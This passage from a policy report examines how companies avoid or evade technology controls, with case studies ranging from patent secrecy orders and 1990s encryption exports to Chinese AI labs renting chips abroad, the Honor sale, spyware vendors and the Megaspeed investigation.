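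The older patents in lines with a secret invention received 41 percent fewer citations while the order was in force, and 45 percent fewer counting up to five years after publication. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave 29 and 33 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the economists repeated the test with orders that had lasted less than a year, the effect disappeared. This is expected, because the patent office did not publish patents before granting them in those years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public.

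De Rassenfosse and colleagues also tried to distinguish a drop in invention from a drop in patenting. Citations fell among firms without Defense Department contracts and in technology classes that had never drawn a secrecy order. Inventors there had little reason to hide their work, so the economists conclude that invention itself declined. This is better evidence of a decline than the wartime data, but it concerns outsiders who never saw the secret invention and does not show what the firms that received the orders did next. The economists also warn that their results may not carry over to voluntary secrecy. The harm to other inventors could well be larger there, since an agency must decide each year whether to renew a secrecy order and nobody reviews a trade secret.

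Hansen reported 6,543 secrecy orders in force in February 2026, up from the official count of 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024, and 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders apply to inventions developed with government support.

Most of today's owners therefore resemble Gross's contractors, among whom he found no decline. Many of today's orders are also looser than the wartime ones. Aftergood's table classes 145 of the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024 as the export-control type, which allows some foreign filing. The present programme probably drives few firms away from patents, but extending it to commercial technology on the wartime scale would likely drive away more.

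### The cryptography orders of 1978

In April 1978, the Patent Office ordered secrecy on two inventions from outside the defence sector at the request of the National Security Agency. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had developed a scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. The orders stopped Davida from discussing his research and Nicolai's group from selling its device. The inventors went to the press and found support in Congress. The office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

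Publicity worked here partly because the inventors were willing to fight in public, which a company with defence customers might not be. The affair also exposed a gap in the agency's powers, because a researcher who only wants to publish a cipher can do so in a journal without going through the Patent Office. The agency's attempt to close the gap ended in the voluntary review of papers that the American Council on Education's committee proposed in 1981. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented even from voluntary review. Authors remained free to ignore the agency's opinion, and a company that kept its ciphers secret had no papers to submit.

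### Private research on uranium enrichment

Atomic energy law leaves much less room for trade secrecy than the Invention Secrecy Act, which depends on a patent application. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or paid for the work.

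In the 1960s, several American companies began developing gas centrifuges with their own money because the method looked cheap enough. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed, which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the government's nuclear programme, treated the companies' results as Restricted Data. They could work only under its security rules and could not share their findings with anyone who lacked clearance. In 1967 the Commission ended the private work because it was concerned that centrifuge technology would spread to other countries.

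These companies could not have escaped the rule by keeping their inventions secret. The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material to describe it either in a patent application or in a report to the government. A firm that does neither is breaking the law, so its silence is evasion, whereas under the Invention Secrecy Act it would be avoidance. It is less settled whether the Constitution lets the government restrict information that private people work out from public sources. The nearest test was the government's 1979 suit against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could decide it.

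A duty to report also works only if officials can find the people who ignore it. This was easier with enrichment, because a company needs uranium and special equipment, and can earn money only by selling to licensed reactor operators. Somebody designing a cipher doesn't need special materials, special equipment or licensed customers.

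## Moving the work abroad

A cipher designer can work in almost any country. A company trying to escape a state's control may move its sales, its development staff, its computing, or its legal seat, meaning the country where it is incorporated and headquartered. Companies rarely move everything, and the state can often still reach them through what stays behind.

| What moves | Rules that may stop applying | Rules that may still apply |
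|---|---|---|
| Sales | Licences for goods leaving the country, if a foreign branch sells foreign-made goods | Reexport rules, if the goods contain controlled technology from home |
| Development staff | Licences for exporting the finished product | Limits on technical help from citizens at home |
| Computing | Limits on where chips may go | Limits on who may use the chips |
| Legal seat | Limits on companies of a given nationality, or on investing in them | Claims over technology that the company developed before it moved |

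### German arms firms after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or buy submarines and tanks, or to keep an air force, and Allied inspectors checked German factories until 1927. Several firms took forbidden work to countries where the inspectors had no authority. The steel and arms company Krupp gave the Swedish gunmaker Bofors patents and know-how in return for a large stake, and Krupp engineers worked on artillery there. In 1922 Krupp and other German shipbuilders set up a design office in the Netherlands, known as IvS, which sold submarine designs to foreign navies. The aircraft maker Junkers opened a factory at Fili, near Moscow, with money from the German army.

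The historian Ian Johnson describes the German army's work in the Soviet Union in *Faustian Bargain* (2021). Until 1933 the army ran a flying school at Lipetsk and a tank school near Kazan, where it tested tanks that German firms had secretly built in Germany. Those tanks broke the Treaty of Versailles, but the Dutch office arguably did not breach the treaty's wording, because a Dutch company was designing submarines for other countries.

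Junkers lost money at Fili and gave up within a few years. The submarine office did better, since a boat it designed for construction in Finland became the prototype for Germany's first new class. German yards therefore had a tested design, and they had also prepared parts in secret, so Germany was able to commission the first submarine of the class in June 1935, eleven days after an agreement with Britain allowed it to have submarines again.

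Relocation thus preserved skills through more than a decade of prohibition. But the German government wanted the work to continue and paid for some of it, so these firms had far more help than a company whose own government opposes the move.

### American encryption in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A modest network of computers could search all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit keys in hours, but nobody could search all the 128-bit keys. Many companies sold foreigners a weakened version of their software, though a few found a way to sell the full-strength version.

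When the Commerce Department took over export controls on encryption at the end of 1996, its rules covered American encryption software wherever it went. They also required Americans to get a licence before giving foreigners technical help intended to develop strong encryption abroad. Software that foreigners wrote abroad without such help fell outside the rules, even if an American company paid for it. Greg Broiles (1999) wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the regulations did not prohibit offshore development as long as US persons did not take part or supply technical data.

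Broiles named two companies that had already used this approach. C2Net, a small Californian firm, sold a secure web server called Stronghold, for which programmers outside the United States had written the encryption. Sun Microsystems, a much larger computer maker, announced in 1997 that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company in which it held a minority stake. Commerce officials then looked into whether Sun had given the Russians technical help. A company like Sun, which knows enough about encryption to choose a good foreign supplier, usually has engineers who could help that supplier, and it must be able to show that they did not.

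RSA Data Security, a Californian company that held patents on one of the most widely used encryption methods, announced a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999 after months of negotiations with the Commerce Department, according to American Banker. Under the agreement, the subsidiary could use no American technology, and no American employee could work on its products. In return, RSA could sell those products abroad with keys of any length and without special licences.

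RSA met these conditions by hiring two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson. They had written SSLeay, a free program that implemented the protocol protecting web traffic, and RSA based the subsidiary's first product on it. According to Tech Monitor, RSA could compete in world markets with rivals such as Ireland's Baltimore Technologies only by moving production offshore. Jim Bidzos, RSA's president, played down the export ban as a motive and praised Australia's cryptographic expertise, though he said the recent loosening of the export rules did not go far enough.

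*RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, a notice that WilmerHale still publishes, describes the part that its predecessor, Hale and Dorr, played as RSA's lawyers. In the message Broiles was answering, another list member recalled that Hale and Dorr had told a different client two years earlier that American rules covered a wholly owned foreign subsidiary. Both pieces of advice could be right, because the rules would have covered a subsidiary that used its parent's code or engineers.

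Little development work left the United States. Young and Hudson lived in Australia, and anyone with an internet connection could already download their program, SSLeay. RSA added its name, customer support and sales network, while its American engineers stayed in the United States and could not work on the new product. Foreign buyers who wanted a well-known supplier benefited a good deal, but a foreign intelligence service gained almost nothing because it could have used SSLeay all along.

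RSA's move would also work only if Australia did not copy the American limits. The month before RSA announced the move, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and dual-use goods, had decided to work towards more uniform encryption controls. Bidzos pointed out that each government would implement the decision for itself.

### Why the encryption controls ended

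Foreign companies were selling strong encryption well before RSA went to Brisbane. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, published in June 1999 by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A December 1997 survey had found 656. At least 167 of the products in the 1999 count used strong algorithms.

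Counts like these do not show how many people bought the products or how well they worked. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe argued that foreign products were at least as good as American ones, so the controls were futile. The Cato Institute opposed the controls on principle, but average quality hardly matters if the aim was to keep strong encryption from hostile governments. A single good foreign product that they could obtain was enough to defeat that aim.

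The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In September 1998 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit encryption more freely, with stronger products available to certain industries. The 56-bit limit was already hard to defend, because two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In September 1999 the administration announced a much larger change, and from January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

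Offshore development, lawsuits, foreign supply and commercial pressure are competing explanations for the loosening of controls. RSA's Brisbane office cannot have caused the first loosening, because Gore's announcement came four months earlier. The dates do not rule out some influence from C2Net, Sun and the other companies that Broiles implied had already used offshore development.

The most important lawsuit concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case. When the government changed the rules, it had not yet lost, but it faced a serious risk of losing. A ruling about publishing source code would have done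 little for companies that sold finished programs and kept their code secret.

Those companies had wide support in Congress, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. Diffie and Landau note that American computer companies earned more than half their revenue abroad, which helps to explain this support, though both of them worked for Sun when they wrote this. The effects of commercial pressure and foreign supply are hard to separate, because the companies' main complaint was that they were losing customers to foreign suppliers.

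Foreign supply was probably the most important factor, because it made the controls look pointless as well as costly. Offshore development mostly resulted from the same foreign expertise that undermined the controls, since RSA could hardly have staffed its Brisbane office without Australians who already knew how to write strong encryption. But offshore development did weaken the government's position in one respect. Once the Commerce Department had agreed that RSA could sell keys of any length from Brisbane, the limit no longer kept RSA's strong encryption from foreigners and mainly determined which country's programmers wrote it.

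### A measured estimate from visa limits

The encryption cases show that firms can move development abroad, but nobody counted the jobs that moved. The economist Britta Glennon measured a similar shift in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), which studies the H-1B visa. American companies use this visa to hire foreign engineers and other specialists. In 2004 the annual cap on new visas for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000, but a company that could not bring an engineer to the United States could still employ one abroad.

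Glennon combined visa records with government data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates. She compared firms that had relied heavily on the visas with firms that had not, because many companies were expanding in India and China anyway and a comparison of each firm before and after 2004 would not have separated out that growth. She also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which the government held because applications far exceeded the cap. Chance decided which firms fell short, so differences between lucky and unlucky firms are unlikely to reflect anything else about them.

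Firms that lost visas hired more people abroad, by enlarging existing affiliates and opening new ones. The growth was concentrated in India and China, which have many engineers, and in Canada, which admits skilled workers more readily. For each visa refused, multinationals added about 0.4 jobs abroad, and the most globalised firms added about 0.9.

If each refusal removed exactly one job in the United States, the leakage rate would be 40 percent on average and 90 percent for the most globalised firms. The true rate could be higher. If firms filled half of the refused positions with people already in the United States, each refusal would have cut American employment by only half a job, and 0.4 jobs abroad would mean a leakage rate of 80 percent.

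Relocation was easier under the visa cap than it would be under many technology controls, for two reasons. The firms Glennon studied were multinationals, which already had foreign offices or knew how to open them. The cap also limited only where a person could work, so a company could freely send that person its code and assign colleagues to help. RSA could not send its code to Brisbane or assign colleagues to help there. A state that restricts technical help as well as exports should expect fewer jobs to leave than the visa figures suggest, if it can detect that help.

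### Manus and its Chinese origins

Moving a company's legal seat abroad can be quicker than building a foreign engineering team, but the history of Manus, an AI agent, shows that it may achieve little. Manus uses a virtual computer to browse the web, write reports and do similar tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025.

Two months later the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. It then closed its China offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains the move as a way around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company'*, gives a broader reason, that foreign money is easier to raise in Singapore.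 *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) says that the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it rebranded itself as Singaporean that summer.

In late December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, and in April 2026 they barred foreign investment in Manus on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta had said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but Stanciuc reports that it did not contest the order.

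The separation took months because Meta had already begun to absorb the company. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Later that month, Mullick reported that Manus's original investors planned to buy it back for $2 billion (*Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*, 2026). On August 11, Manus told its users that it would become independent again and, on August 24, delete some of the data they had created since the purchase. By early September it was operating independently under its founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

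The move to Singapore had dealt with the American rule, which depended on whether the company was Chinese, but it did not cut the ties that mattered to Beijing. Engineers in China had developed the first version of the agent, and moving the company could not change that. China Money Network interprets the order as part of an effort to stop American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property.

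Beijing could also put pressure on the buyer. Meta's services are blocked in China, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad, and Meta's annual report for 2024 attributed about a tenth of its revenue to China. That gave Meta a reason to obey, however strong or weak China's legal claim over a Singapore company was. A buyer with no Chinese revenue might have resisted, so the order may be a weaker precedent than it looks. The order also undid only the sale, since Manus announced that it would become independent again, not that it would move back to China.

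### Renting chips abroad

Chinese AI laboratories have mostly kept their headquarters and staff in China and moved their computing abroad. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a laboratory can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its training data there, and bring the trained model back. According to Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the data-centre company GDS Holdings, quoted in Asia Times, this works because the controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

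This was lawful because of an old interpretation of the word "export". BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice came long before anyone trained large language models on rented chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have closed the gap, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

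The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The companies usually leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms.

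Some Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an automatically written summary of press coverage. Despite that title, renting the servers was avoidance by this report's definitions, because the American rule did not apply. Smuggling the same chips into China would be evasion. Avoidance and evasion can be hard to tell apart from outside, and American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers, also diverted chips to China.

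Some work stayed in China. Chinese companies cannot legally send private data out of the country, so a laboratory that adapts a model to a local client's data has to do it there. DeepSeek trained its models in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. Chinese companies were also using more domestic chips for inference, which is running a trained model to answer users' requests. Companies that moved training abroad did so because it needed the best chips and could use data they were allowed to export.

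The November 2026 rule shifted the main basis for control from the chip's location to the customer's nationality. It applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to customers from China or another covered country. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that this is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

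Several provisions are meant to prevent further avoidance. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across sites that operate as one. The rule applies if an owner starts serving a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, even if the owner took no part in the original purchase. It also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Overseas data centres that serve customers in the covered countries must identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

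A Malaysian data centre may have no office or staff in the United States, which would make fines hard to collect, so BIS relies partly on the centre's need for more chips. Centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat should work less well on operators that already have all the chips they want. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

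The early effects are modest. The hourly cost of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer chip, fell 7 percent between the end of October and November 24, from $7.72 to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The head of Liquid Compute, which tracks these prices, said that Asian data centres are trying to sell their capacity to American customers (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). If they succeed, the chips will stay in use but with different customers, which is what the American government wants.

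Malaysia has more to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). That gives it reason to welcome Chinese customers, but its data centres also depend on American chips, so it can't easily ignore the rule.

The best evidence of how much the rented chips mattered comes from the laboratories that may lose them. People familiar with Moonshot AI told The Business Times that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If the interval depended only on computing, this doubling would mean that Moonshot got at least half of its computing abroad. That estimate is rough, because the interval also depends on staff, data and ideas, and the sources are anonymous. Moonshot's rival Z.AI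 may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, partly because of the rule. But that model was already late, in part because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one.

A laboratory whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore falls outside the new rule's test. This gives Chinese laboratories a reason to move their legal seat, as Manus did. Beijing's order against the Manus sale makes moving less attractive, because a laboratory that left could still face Chinese claims over its technology and would have trouble selling itself to an American buyer. For now, both governments' rules encourage Chinese laboratories to make do with the chips they can get at home, and a laboratory that wants to stay on good terms with Beijing will probably do so.

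## Splitting companies and trading through intermediaries

Manus moved its legal seat but remained a single company. A firm can also stay where it is and transfer a business to another company, or have another company buy for it. This can work because many controls name a legal entity, and courts treat a company as legally separate from its shareholders and from any other company they own. If BIS puts a manufacturer on the Entity List, exporters may not need a licence to sell to its subsidiary, even if the manufacturer owns every share and the two firms share a building.

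For years before September 2025, BIS advised exporters that a listed firm's subsidiaries, parents and sister companies were legally distinct from it. It also asked exporters to watch for signs that a buyer would pass the goods on.

*Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) explains that international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad but mostly not foreigners abroad. The usual test of a company's nationality is where it is incorporated. The European Union's sanctions over cyberattacks, for example, bind any company formed under a member state's law, wherever it operates. By that test, the French subsidiary of a Texan company is French, so international law mostly doesn't let the United States regulate what it does abroad.

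### Dresser France and the Siberian pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the pipeline's compressors. But American companies had subsidiaries in Europe, and European firms held licences to build American designs, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to both.

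Dresser (France), which made compressors, was one of the firms this affected. Dresser Industries of Dallas owned a Liechtenstein company, which owned nearly all of the French one (Appleton, *Dresser Industries*, 1984). Dresser (France) had agreed to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline, using technology its parent had licensed to it in 1976. The French government ordered it to deliver them, and employees who refused faced civil and criminal penalties.

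The two Dresser companies asked an American court for protection on August 23, according to *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1982). Three days later, Dresser (France) shipped three compressors to Riga. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department applied for an order barring the company from any transaction involving American goods or technical data, and a hearing commissioner granted it that day. The order cut French engineers off from design data on a company computer in Pittsburgh. Twelve days later, the department narrowed the order to oil and gas technology. The department took similar action against five other European firms, including John Brown in Scotland, which had shipped six turbines with General Electric rotors.

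Dresser argued that a French company working in France was outside American jurisdiction. The government answered that jurisdiction depended on who controlled the company. It had a deposition from the president of Dresser's compressor group, who had the authority to tell the French firm whether to obey the French order. The government also accused Dresser (France) of encouraging France to issue that order, which would mean the firm had helped create the conflict it was using as a defence.

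American judges twice refused to suspend the sanctions, but they applied the ordinary test for emergency relief and never decided whether the United States had jurisdiction. A Dutch court addressed that question in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). It ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment it had withheld because of the ban. According to Appleton, the court reasoned in part that the United States could not justify the ban as self-protection unless its national security or creditworthiness was at stake.

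The European Community also protested, denying in *EC Comments* that a link between parent and subsidiary could make a European company American. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view in June 1982, when it held that a company incorporated in New York was American although a Japanese firm owned all of it. On the other side, *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argued that Congress had clearly meant export controls to cover foreign subsidiaries. The courts never settled the matter, because Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982.

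Appleton considers the controls an overwhelming failure, since the compressors reached the Soviet Union. But the United States could punish Dresser (France) without winning the argument about its nationality, because the company needed American parts and data. Companies with no American parent can be vulnerable in the same way. Voetelink describes how the threat of American sanctions led Allseas, a Dutch-Swiss pipelaying company, to stop work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost overnight. Unlike Allseas, Dresser (France) had a direct order from its own government to go ahead.

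### Counting ownership

The Reagan administration was trying to control the foreign subsidiaries of an American company. When the parent is the target of the control, a state can apply the same restrictions to companies that the parent owns. BIS did this in September 2025 with a rule that DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls the "50% Affiliates Rule". Exporters had to treat a foreign company as listed if companies on the Entity List, or on certain other lists, together owned at least half of it. The Treasury Department had long used a similar test for financial sanctions.

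Suppose BIS has listed two firms, L and M, and an exporter wants to sell to a chipmaker that is not on any list. The exporter adds up the stakes that L and M hold directly in the chipmaker. If a holding company also owns a stake in the chipmaker, that entire stake counts if L and M together own at least half of the holding company. Otherwise, none of it counts.

| Who owns the chipmaker | Stake that counts | Does the rule apply? |
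|---|---|---|
| L owns 30%, M owns 20% | 30 + 20 = 50% | Yes |
| L owns 30%, M owns 19% | 30 + 19 = 49% | No |
| L owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40%; M owns 10% | 40 + 10 = 50% | Yes |
| L owns 49% of a holding company that owns 100% | 0% | No |

The last two rows show that the count can differ widely from the listed firms' financial interest. In the third row, L receives 24 percent of the chipmaker's profits (60 percent of 40 percent) and M receives 10 percent, for a total of 34 percent. In the fourth row, L receives 49 percent, but the rule does not apply.

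Any numerical threshold misses firms just below it. This one also measures ownership rather than influence, and a listed firm with 49 percent of a company may still choose its directors if the other shares are spread among many holders. BIS dealt with part of the problem by telling exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further. An exporter that knew a listed firm held a stake but could not find out its size had to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

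The rule was in force for about six weeks. Beijing objected strongly and introduced new controls on rare-earth exports. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, both governments suspended their measures. When BIS extended its suspension into January 2027, it deferred considering the public's comments on the original rule to a later rulemaking.

For now, an unlisted subsidiary is therefore not restricted merely because its parent is listed. BIS can still add subsidiaries to the list by name, which takes longer but gives Beijing less to object to at once.

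### The sale of Honor

An ownership test does not cover a business that the listed company has sold. BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. This cut Huawei off from most advanced phone chips.

That November, Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a new company called Shenzhen Zhixin. The buyers were more than 30 of Honor's dealers and agents and a company owned by the Shenzhen city government. Reuters had reported a price of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in running the business.

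Suppliers accepted the separation. In January 2021 Honor announced partnerships with Qualcomm, Intel and other chip companies, and later that year it began selling phones with Google's apps again. By early 2022 it was selling nearly a fifth of the smartphones in China.

Many of Honor's staff had come from Huawei. In August 2021 a group of Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to put Honor on the Entity List, arguing that Huawei had sold it to escape the controls. The Washington Post reported the following month that the departments responsible were evenly split. Defense and Energy wanted to list Honor, while Commerce and State opposed it. Honor was not added to the list.

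Huawei's sale of Honor was lawful avoidance, but whether it defeated the control depends on what the control was for. If officials wanted to weaken Huawei, they had some success, because Huawei lost a brand that had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year, although it was paid for the sale. If they wanted to keep American chips away from the engineers who had worked for Huawei, the sale undid part of the control, since many of those engineers could now buy the chips under another company's name. The Affiliates Rule would not have changed this, because Huawei kept no stake in Honor.

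Officials would need to ask who controls the business, because a sale between companies under common control can look much like a real one on paper. In 2007 Huawei moved its shares in Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, to another company that Huawei also controlled. After Reuters reported on Skycom's links to Huawei, Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, told a bank that Skycom was merely a business partner. American prosecutors charged her with fraud. In 2021 she agreed to a statement of facts acknowledging that Huawei had controlled Skycom, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

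Proving control usually takes evidence from inside a company, such as who appoints the managers and who can sign for the bank accounts. Ownership is easier to check if the country has a good company register. Drafters of AI bills face the same choice between ownership and control when they define which company counts as a developer.

### Spyware vendors

Vendors of spyware, software that secretly gives someone else access to a phone or computer, can have complicated corporate structures. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts 561 entities in the spyware market across 46 countries between 1992 and 2024. These include vendors, holding companies, investors, suppliers, resellers and individuals. The first edition, a year earlier, counted 435 in 42 countries.

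The market probably grew more slowly than these totals suggest. The second edition added 130 entities, but only 43 dated from 2024. The rest were older, and the researchers had not found them or connected them to the market before. Graham and colleagues call their data a snapshot and think it almost certainly undercounts resellers.

The project found that vendors often change their names, alter their corporate structures and move between jurisdictions. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the Israeli vendor Candiru had registered under five names between 2014 and 2020, the last of them Saito Tech. The Italian vendor Hacking Team, which had a large leak of its files in 2015, now operates as Memento Labs. Firms also rename themselves to escape bad publicity, lawsuits or old debts, so a new name alone is weak evidence that a vendor is trying to avoid export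 controls.

The United States responded by listing more names. When BIS put Candiru on the Entity List in 2021, it included the company's other names as aliases, so changing its name to Saito Tech did not help it avoid the restrictions. Atlantic Council's *Markets Matter* (2024) describes a harder case, Intellexa, which has operated as a corporate group, an alliance with other vendors and a wider consortium. In March 2024 the Treasury Department sanctioned five of its companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, and two people. Sanctioning people helps because the same founders often start the next company.

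A listing restricts only the dealings that the law behind it covers. The Entity List restricts supplying a company with goods, software and technology, not buying its shares. Graham and colleagues report that an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Saito Tech in early 2025, while it was still on the list. They call this a contradiction and an enforcement gap, but the investment need not have broken any export rule. Across the sample, the number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year.

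Resellers make the market even more opaque. Graham and colleagues identify ten in Mexico alone. Mexican government documents show that government buyers obtained Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, through resellers, under contracts that appear to have obscured both the product and its maker. Panagiotopoulos (2026) writes in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that intermediaries have enabled sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented.

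Researchers learned about the Mexican resellers largely from leaked files and from documents that later Mexican governments released, and company registers were little help. The registers in Czechia and the United Kingdom show a company's former names, officers and investment history, but those in Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands show little or nothing. An exporter applying a 50 percent test to a company in the second group may be unable to find the ownership percentages.

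### Megaspeed and the Nvidia chips

An intermediary can be an independent firm that lawfully buys a controlled product and then unlawfully passes it on. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out computing, did this with Nvidia's chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

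Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's technology and had begun as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It was not on the Entity List until November 2026. Renting its chips to Chinese customers abroad could be lawful, unlike sending them to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account of their Megaspeed investigation on November 16. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took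 over the criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1.

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason BIS gave, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. It can list a company on this basis without proving a crime, which in principle makes listing much faster than prosecution, but here the listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling.

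Officials dispute the reasons for the delay. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, who said that the State, Treasury and War departments had supported listing Megaspeed and that Commerce still had to explain why it took so long. BIS will now normally refuse licences to supply the company, which may also find it harder to get spare parts and updates for the chips it already has. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore's investigation is continuing.

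Congress has concentrated on what Nvidia knew. On December 1 two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 11 hours behind closed doors. Huang said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. Meeks did not say that those chips came from Megaspeed. On December 3 Huang also told senators that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips (YAC News, 2026, *Huang admits Nvidia chips smuggled to China*). Both admissions concern smuggling in general, which prosecutors had already alleged in other cases.

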